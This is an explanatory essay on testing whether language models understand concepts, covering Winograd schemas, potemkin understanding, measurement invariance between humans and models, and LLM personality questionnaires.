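Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* describes Winograd schemas, which were meant to prevent shortcuts. Each is a pair of sentences that differ by a word that changes what a pronoun refers to. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", "it" refers to the cup, but if we replace "full" with "empty", "it" refers to the bottle. By 2021, models scored about 97% on one set of these questions, roughly as well as people. But many of the questions allowed shortcuts. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", a model can pick the sports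 car because "sports car" and "fast" often occur together.

One response was to give credit only if a model got both sentences in a pair right. Guessing gives a 50% chance of getting one sentence right but only a 25% chance of getting both. Models had scored close to 90% on a larger set of questions, but they did much worse than people when they had to get both sentences right. These results are for models from 2021 and are weak evidence about current ones.

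Even this stricter marking wouldn't catch the sports-car shortcut. If we change "faster" to "slower", the pronoun refers to the mail truck, and the shortcut gives that answer too, because mail trucks are slow. The best changes make a suspected shortcut give a wrong answer, which here means swapping the vehicles. In "The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster", someone who follows the sentence will pick the truck, while a model that relies on the usual speeds of vehicles will pick the car.

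An examiner can also ask follow-up questions, as in Turing's examination. Suppose there are five questions, and a model has a 90% chance of answering each one well if it understands the subject and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If success on one question doesn't make success on the next more likely, its chance of answering all five well is about 59% with understanding and 8% without. If it does answer all five well, our confidence that it understands should rise from 50% to about 88%. But if one shortcut works on all five questions, the last four add no evidence, and our confidence should stay at the 60% it reached after the first. Five questions that each need a different kind of reasoning are therefore better evidence than fifty versions of one question.

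### Relevant differences and prejudice

The calculation also suggests which differences between a student and a model could undermine the inference from good answers to understanding. A difference is relevant if it changes how likely either of them is to give those answers with or without understanding. Having read the answers beforehand is relevant because it makes good answers likely even without understanding. Being made of silicon isn't relevant by itself, but it would be if someone showed that silicon can't support understanding.

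Cappelen and Dever propose another check, the Anti-Discrimination Response. Before we say models can't think or speak because they lack something, we should ask whether any people lack it too. Shanahan, for example, thinks models don't share the human "form of life" that lets people understand and trust one another. Cappelen and Dever answer that people who can't live as most others do, or choose not to, can still think and speak.

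This is a good reply to anyone who says that a certain feature is *necessary* for understanding, because one person who understands without it refutes the claim. It is a weaker reply to someone who says that the feature affects how much we can infer from a test. Suppose a student remembers every page she has read, word for word. She may understand physics well, but a wise teacher won't test her with questions from the textbook. This is fair, because the teacher would do the same for any student with that memory, and can do the same for a model.

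Some proposed differences are harder to assess this way. If someone holds that understanding requires consciousness or a connection between words and the world, their objection is about what understanding is, and better tests may not affect it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about whether models have humanlike abilities to disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The parity argument doesn't settle these disagreements, but it does require anyone who raises such an objection to defend their account of understanding and explain how we know that other people meet it.

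### When a failure means little

People can also be unfair to models by concluding too much from their failures. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applied psychologists' distinction between competence and performance to machines. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they do under particular conditions. A tired speaker may get lost in a long sentence even though she knows the grammar of her language. Firestone argued that we should make the same allowance for machines, and that comparisons should place similar limits on people and machines.

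In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Lampinen revisited research that had suggested models were worse than people at sentences such as "The plants that the gardener near the gates waters are dying", in which the verbs "waters" and "are" have to match different nouns. The people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had. He also reexamined the earlier results and found that the people might have been guessing on the hardest sentences at first.

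Failing an unfair test is weaker evidence that a model lacks understanding. Suppose again that we start out 50% confident that a model understands something, and that it has a 90% chance of passing if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A failure should then lower our confidence to about 10%. If missing instructions reduce the 90% chance to 30%, a failure should lower our confidence only to about 42%, so a researcher who ignored the missing instructions would be far too sure that the model doesn't understand.

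Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, describe this mistake as overlooking factors that stop a model from showing what it can do. They also describe the bias of dismissing a model's successful method merely because people don't use it. No child adds numbers by turning them into angles, as the network does, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the method, because it works for every sum the network could receive. If a method works only on familiar questions, however, we can object to it without mentioning how people think.

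Some failures are harder to excuse. In an old puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them at a time, without leaving the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the grain. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that the boat was big enough for everything, and it still gave the usual series of crossings. When they asked it to read the puzzle carefully and not assume it was familiar, it put everything in the boat at once. They compare ChatGPT to a student who reads too quickly. The comparison is reasonable because it led to a prediction they could test.

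They also tried adding that the grain would eat the fox if the farmer left them together. This makes the puzzle impossible, because whatever he takes first, one of the two things he leaves behind will eat the other. ChatGPT gave the usual solution, and when they pointed out the problem, it only changed what the farmer took first. Cappelen and Dever suggest that such failures may occur under conditions that are abnormal for a model, just as a hollow mask can look like an ordinary face because we are used to seeing faces that stick out. But we can say what is unusual about the mask and predict which other objects will fool people. Unless someone can do the same for the puzzle, we should count the failure against the model's grasp of it.

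Cappelen and Dever argue that such mistakes don't show that ChatGPT has no mind, because eight-year-olds also contradict themselves, make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have minds. This is a fair reply to someone who denies that models have any beliefs. But a teacher usually wants to know whether a child understands a particular topic, such as decimals, and having a mind doesn't guarantee that.

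### Whether people would meet the standard

Buckner (2023), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that researchers often compare machines with an idealized picture of human thinking. We may notice that a model fails when someone rewords a question, and forget how often people fail in the same way. Cappelen and Dever note that there is some psychological evidence of a reversal curse in people. They suggest that people who have heard that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer might not remember this when asked who Pfeiffer is, because they have no other interest in her. They don't claim that people would do as badly as GPT-4, and say that finding out would take a study.

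Before we set a standard for models, we should give the same test to people who we already agree understand the subject. If most of them fail, the standard is too high, or we have been too generous to people. If we required perfection, for example, most of the physics graduate students whom Hestenes interviewed would fail. Likewise, a good mathematics student can understand everything in her course and still fail to solve a FrontierMath problem, so a model that fails to solve it might understand that course too.

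It would be unfair to replace a test only because a model had passed it, and some people suspect researchers of doing this to avoid admitting that models understand. But the test of arguments on which BERT did so well had a real fault, and someone who could follow the arguments would have had no trouble with the corrected version. A rule that one careless answer shows a model never understood a subject would be much harder to defend, because hardly any student could meet that standard.

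## How well human tests work on language models

A few good questions can show whether students understand a concept, because students tend to misunderstand it in predictable ways. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue that such a test may not work on a language model, because the model could misunderstand the concept in a way that no student would.

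### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues use the haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, as their main example. An *interpretation* of a concept is a rule that sorts every piece of text relevant to it, such as a poem or a proposed definition, into valid and invalid. It is a function f from the set X of all such texts to {0, 1}, where 1 means valid. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have.

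Someone who thinks that the middle line needs eight syllables has a wrong interpretation, but all her haikus will be wrong in the same way. Suppose, to keep things simple, that people only ever have four interpretations of "haiku", and that we ask them about three poems:

| Interpretation | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem? | Is a 6-6-5 poem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, seven and five syllables (correct) | yes | no | no |
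| Five, eight and five syllables | no | yes | no |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | yes | no | yes |
| Any three short lines | yes | yes | yes |

One poem is not enough to test someone's understanding. A person who rejects the 6-6-5 poem might have the correct interpretation, or she might think the middle line needs eight syllables. If she also accepts the 5-7-5 poem, only the correct interpretation fits both answers. These two questions are therefore a keystone set, a smallest set of questions that only people who understand the concept would answer entirely correctly.

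Suppose that a model accepts any three-line poem whose first line has five syllables. It accepts the 5-7-5 poem and rejects the 6-6-5 one, so it answers the keystone set correctly. But it also accepts the 5-8-5 poem. The question about the 5-8-5 poem is a potemkin, which is a question about a concept that a model gets wrong despite answering the concept's keystone set correctly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades meant to look like real settlements.

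Real models make stranger mistakes, such as explaining a rule correctly and then failing to apply it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explained that a haiku has a 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Mancoridis and colleagues then asked it to complete a haiku whose first line was a blank followed by "man", and it suggested "Old", which has one syllable instead of the four needed. It also stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but when asked for a length that would make a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4, which is too short because 2 and 4 add up to less than 7.

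### When a keystone set works on a model

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, a keystone set is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, which means that models can interpret the concept in exactly the ways that people can. Their definitions support a more generous condition. It is enough that every interpretation a model could have is one that a person could have (F_l ⊆ F_h):

1. Suppose that a model answers every question in a keystone set correctly.
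2. By the condition, a person could have the model's interpretation.
3. By the definition of a keystone set, the only interpretation a person could have that gets all these questions right is the correct one.
4. So the model has the correct interpretation.

Human tests can work on models that don't make every mistake people make. The two haiku questions would work just as well if no model ever called for eight syllables in the middle line.

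Even this condition is stricter than necessary. A model that rejected every poem would interpret the concept as no person does, but it would fail the question about the 5-7-5 poem. A strange misinterpretation spoils the test only if it gives the correct answer to every keystone question. The paper's abstract claims that human tests are valid for models *only if* models misunderstand concepts as people do, which doesn't follow from the definitions. But people who write tests for students have no reason to include questions that would catch a model's strange mistakes, so their tests catch them only by luck.

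A model's exam score may be useful even if the model has potemkins. If it gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right, we can expect it to get about 95% of similar questions right. The problem arises when someone concludes from the score that the model can also do other things a person with that score could do.

### Defining 32 concepts and using them

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy of persisting with something because one has already invested in it. They treated a definition as the keystone, since they thought that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then checked whether a model could use the concepts it had defined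 correctly:

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Is this poem a haiku? | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | Write a haiku about friendship that uses the word "shield" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | What could fill this blank to make the poem a haiku? | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate, for classifying, is double the share of questions the models got wrong, which was about 27%. The researchers doubled it so that guessing, which gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. They did not double the other two rates, because a model can't get 50% on those tasks by guessing.

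The results also varied a lot between subjects. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, misclassified 9% of the examples from game theory but 41% of those about psychological biases. The examples of biases were posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. A model that disagreed with the majority may have misunderstood the bias, or the post may have been unclear.

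The generating task required more than knowing the concept. In game theory, a model might have to write a table of payoffs in which one player's best strategy is to choose her first action with a probability of exactly 0.3. Two models failed every task of this kind. Another possible instruction, to write a symmetric game in which every number is different, seems impossible to follow, because two players who make the same choice in a symmetric game receive the same payoff. This affected at most seven of the 224 responses, so it doesn't explain the 40%, but some of the other failures may have been arithmetic mistakes by a model that had the right concept.

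### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might consistently apply one wrong version of it, as Benny did with decimals, or it might have no consistent version. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether these fitted the concept. A model is incoherent if, for instance, it gives "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and then classifies the pair as not being one.

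The researchers doubled these scores too, so the average incoherence of 0.22 means that a model's own answers conflicted 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, or 32%. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, scored only 0.03 and 0.04, or 1.5% and 2%.

A model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, more than GPT-4o did. Some of its concepts may have been consistent but mistaken, or it may have had the right concepts but trouble applying them to an unfinished example.

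The researchers also developed a method that doesn't need human markers. They gave each model questions from MMLU, a benchmark of many school and professional subjects. When a model got one right, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. It also had to write a version of each answer with a subtle error and grade those. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong.

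Across all the models, 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones, a figure that Mancoridis and colleagues doubled and reported as 0.62. For o3-mini the figure was 33%, although it had hardly ever disagreed with its own examples in the first test. The researchers call these figures a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a lenient grader would miss some wrong answers. That is true only if every mismatch shows that the model misunderstood the concept. A mismatch could also occur if a model failed to put an error into an answer when asked, then correctly graded that answer as right.

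### No students took the test

The study has no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concepts would not make, and treating "Old man" as a line of five syllables is a convincing one. But they chose these examples to illustrate the point, so the examples don't show how often people would fail the other tasks.

A definition also may not be a keystone for people. Some of the graduate students Hestenes interviewed didn't understand Newton's third law, though they could presumably recite it. Many students could probably define a mixed-strategy equilibrium but fail to construct one. If people can also misapply a definition they state correctly, a model that does so misunderstands the concept in a way that a person could.

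Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that we might need to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times, not just state it, before we say she understands it. So they tried larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then classified ten more examples correctly. The larger sets helped only a little. But ten out of ten is a strict standard. If mistakes are independent, a student who gets each question right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

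Their definition of understanding is just as strict, because an interpretation that is wrong about even one poem does not count as the correct one. It is more useful to ask how often a model is wrong and on what kinds of question, which the study's error rates help to answer.

Some of the failures may also reflect a difficulty with sounds, since the number that identifies a token doesn't indicate how many syllables the token has or what it rhymes with. A model that knows what a haiku is might therefore miscount the syllables in one, just as a person who had learned English entirely from books might. Difficulty with sounds can't explain the errors in game theory.

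All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the study on 2026 models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. An explicit question might be whether a shopper knows that the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and an applied question might be whether she will pay for it. On one benchmark, models did between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points better on the explicit questions. On a second, the gap was never larger than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions. Extra help in the prompt or further training reduced some of the gaps, which suggests that some of the failures came from how researchers asked the questions. So models can still say what someone knows without using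 it to predict what she will do, but how often this happens depends heavily on the model and the test.

### Do models make students' mistakes?

Keystone sets work on models whose mistakes are all ones that people make. The Force Concept Inventory seems well suited to checking whether a model's mistakes are like this, because researchers have spent years studying the mistakes students make on it. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT answered 18 of the inventory's 30 questions correctly, or 60%. Hestenes and colleagues consider a score of about 60% the minimum a student needs to solve problems effectively.

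Several of ChatGPT's errors were ones that students also make. More than once, it chose an answer in which a moving object immediately travels in the direction of a new push, regardless of its earlier motion. It also chose an answer in which the object returns to its original motion when the push ends. Two other answers fitted the belief that the active object exerts more force than the passive one, which also leads students to think that the truck pushes harder than the car.

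However, a multiple-choice test exaggerates how much a model's mistakes resemble students' mistakes. According to *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015), the wrong options in tests of this kind are usually common student misconceptions, so any wrong answer will look like a student's mistake, even if it was chosen at random. A model with a bizarre idea about forces couldn't express it, because none of the options would match. ChatGPT chose answers based on the same misconception several times, which is more informative than a single wrong answer, but researchers would have to ask open questions and read the explanations to find mistakes that no student makes.

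Models might share students' misconceptions about force, since many people who write about force have them too. Models have less opportunity to pick up human mistakes on subjects that people rarely get wrong in writing. For example, people don't write that "Old man" has five syllables. So the condition for a valid test might hold for some concepts and fail for others.

The 60% score is from early 2023 and doesn't describe current models. A high score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the inventory is so widely used that its questions may be in the training data. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) broadened the comparison by using physics inventories on several subjects, in several languages, with a system that can process more than text. Varying the language is a useful check. If a model answers a question about a falling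 ball correctly in English but not in Finnish, the error is better evidence of weak Finnish than of weak physics.

### Measurement invariance

The same thing can happen with people, as with the graduate student who lost marks on the inventory because his English was poor. A given score from someone like him indicates more knowledge of physics than the same score from a native speaker.

A test has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same quality in the same way in two groups, so that equal scores mean the same thing. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this definition:

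F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the quality the test is meant to measure, y is how much of it someone has, g is the group she belongs to, and F is the probability distribution of the scores. The equation means that once we know how much physics someone knows, learning her group doesn't change our prediction of her score.

In the invented example, students had a 5% chance of passing the test without understanding, and models had a 60% chance. That test is not invariant, because students and models that equally lack understanding would get very different results. Potemkins can also make a test non-invariant, because they let a model that misunderstands a concept correctly answer questions that a person who misunderstood it would get wrong.

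Sühr and colleagues point out that we can't assume invariance even between two models. MMLU has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law, so if we average over all the questions, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry. Further training on legal texts could raise a model's score considerably, but it would be odd to say that the training had made the model more intelligent in general.

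### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have studied invariance between people and models mostly with personality questionnaires. These have no right answers, so researchers look at which answers tend to occur together. People who say they worry a lot, for example, also tend to say they get upset easily. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds such groups of questions and estimates how strongly each question relates to the trait behind its group. This estimate is called the question's loading.

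Sühr and colleagues give the example of a statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire a hundred times. The trait therefore accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers (the loading squared), but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

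This comparison treats a hundred runs of one model like a hundred people, but they may be more like one person answering the questionnaire a hundred times. Her answers would vary a little with her mood and attention, and we wouldn't expect that variation to reveal the structure of human personality. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is debatable.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 people and about 400 times each to three GPT models. The people's answers sorted the questions into roughly the expected groups, but the models' answers did not. In two of the models, the largest group consisted almost entirely of questions worded in the opposite direction from the rest, regardless of topic. The third model gave the same answer to some questions every time,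 which made factor analysis impossible. The researchers had also planned a formal test of invariance between people and models, but the models' answers were too disorderly for it.

GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but probably neither this score nor its score for honesty and humility measured what it was supposed to. In people, the two scores go in opposite directions, whereas GPT-3.5's runs with higher scores for cruelty also tended to have higher scores for honesty and humility. Average scores would have hidden this relationship between the two traits.

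Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided treating one model as a crowd by comparing 56 different models with 20,993 people. They used the fact that good questionnaires ask about each trait in both directions. On a scale from 1 to 5, a neurotic person will tend to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who just likes to agree will agree with both. This makes it possible to separate the trait from the bias:

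trait = 3 + (average for "worry" questions − average for "cool" questions) / 2

bias = (average for "worry" questions + average for "cool" questions) / 2 − 3

A person who averages 4 on the first kind of question and 2 on the second has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every question.

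Bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, but only 9–16% of the differences between people. It was weaker in the ten proprietary models, which were the most capable, but still stronger than in an average person. Most models scored near the middle of the scale for every trait. This is evidence against another explanation, that developers train their models to have similar characters, which leaves bias to explain most of the remaining differences. If that were so, we would expect the models to be alike in being, say, unusually calm or agreeable.

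Models do better when researchers ask them to imitate particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave models information about real people and had them answer as those people would. In many conditions, the models' answers formed the same groups as people's. In others, they did so only after the researchers removed some questions, or not at all. Matching groups is weaker than full invariance, which also requires equal loadings. The results suggest that models have learned how people's answers go together, but not that they have the traits the questions measure.

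### From questionnaires to exams

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving models human tests, including exams, and develop tests specifically for AI. But their evidence is about personality, and they don't check any exam for invariance. An arithmetic exam differs from a questionnaire because 95 is the right answer to 36 + 59 whoever gives it, so we can tell that a model got the sum right without factor analysis. We need invariance only when we conclude from the model's score that it has the same grasp of arithmetic as a student with that score.

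Researchers can check such a conclusion by looking at the pattern of choices behind a score. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, did this with a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. People and models played the employee against a computer program that adapted to their choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The researchers also fitted mathematical descriptions of different strategies to each player's choices. The strategy that best fitted people's choices accounts for how a player's own moves will affect the opponent's next move.

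The same study shows that a higher score can be misleading. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned an average of 14.2 per round when the researchers simply asked for its choice. When they had it predict the employer's move first and then used the best response to that prediction, the average rose to 22.4. Yet Gemini's predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, so the higher score did not mean it had predicted its opponent well. GPT-4.1 also improved under this method, from 18.5 to 27.8, but its predictions were better than chance.

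### What people expect after one good answer

Most people who use a model never see its test scores and instead decide what else to trust it with after seeing it answer a few questions. In 2024, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan set out to measure this pattern of inference, which they called the human generalization function. Mancoridis and colleagues cite that work as evidence that models don't reliably succeed and fail where people expect them to.

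We learn to infer one ability from another through our experience with people. Someone who sees a colleague solve a difficult integral will trust her to add up a restaurant bill, because almost everyone who can solve the integral can also add. If a model's abilities don't go together in this way, the same inference can lead to mistakes, and a better model can even lead to more of them.

Suppose there are 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Model A gets 45 of each right, while model B gets 49 easy ones and 20 hard ones right. Model A is much better overall, with 90 right answers to model B's 69. But a person who has seen model A answer hard questions will probably trust it with all 100 and get 10 wrong answers. If she has seen model B fail at hard questions, she will use it only for the easy ones and get one wrong answer out of 50.

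These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether a model's mistakes are like ours. If model A made all its mistakes on the hardest questions, she would know which answers to check. Because half are on easy questions, she has to check everything or accept that she will miss some. She may learn from experience where a model tends to go wrong, but she will have to start again if the next version has different weaknesses.
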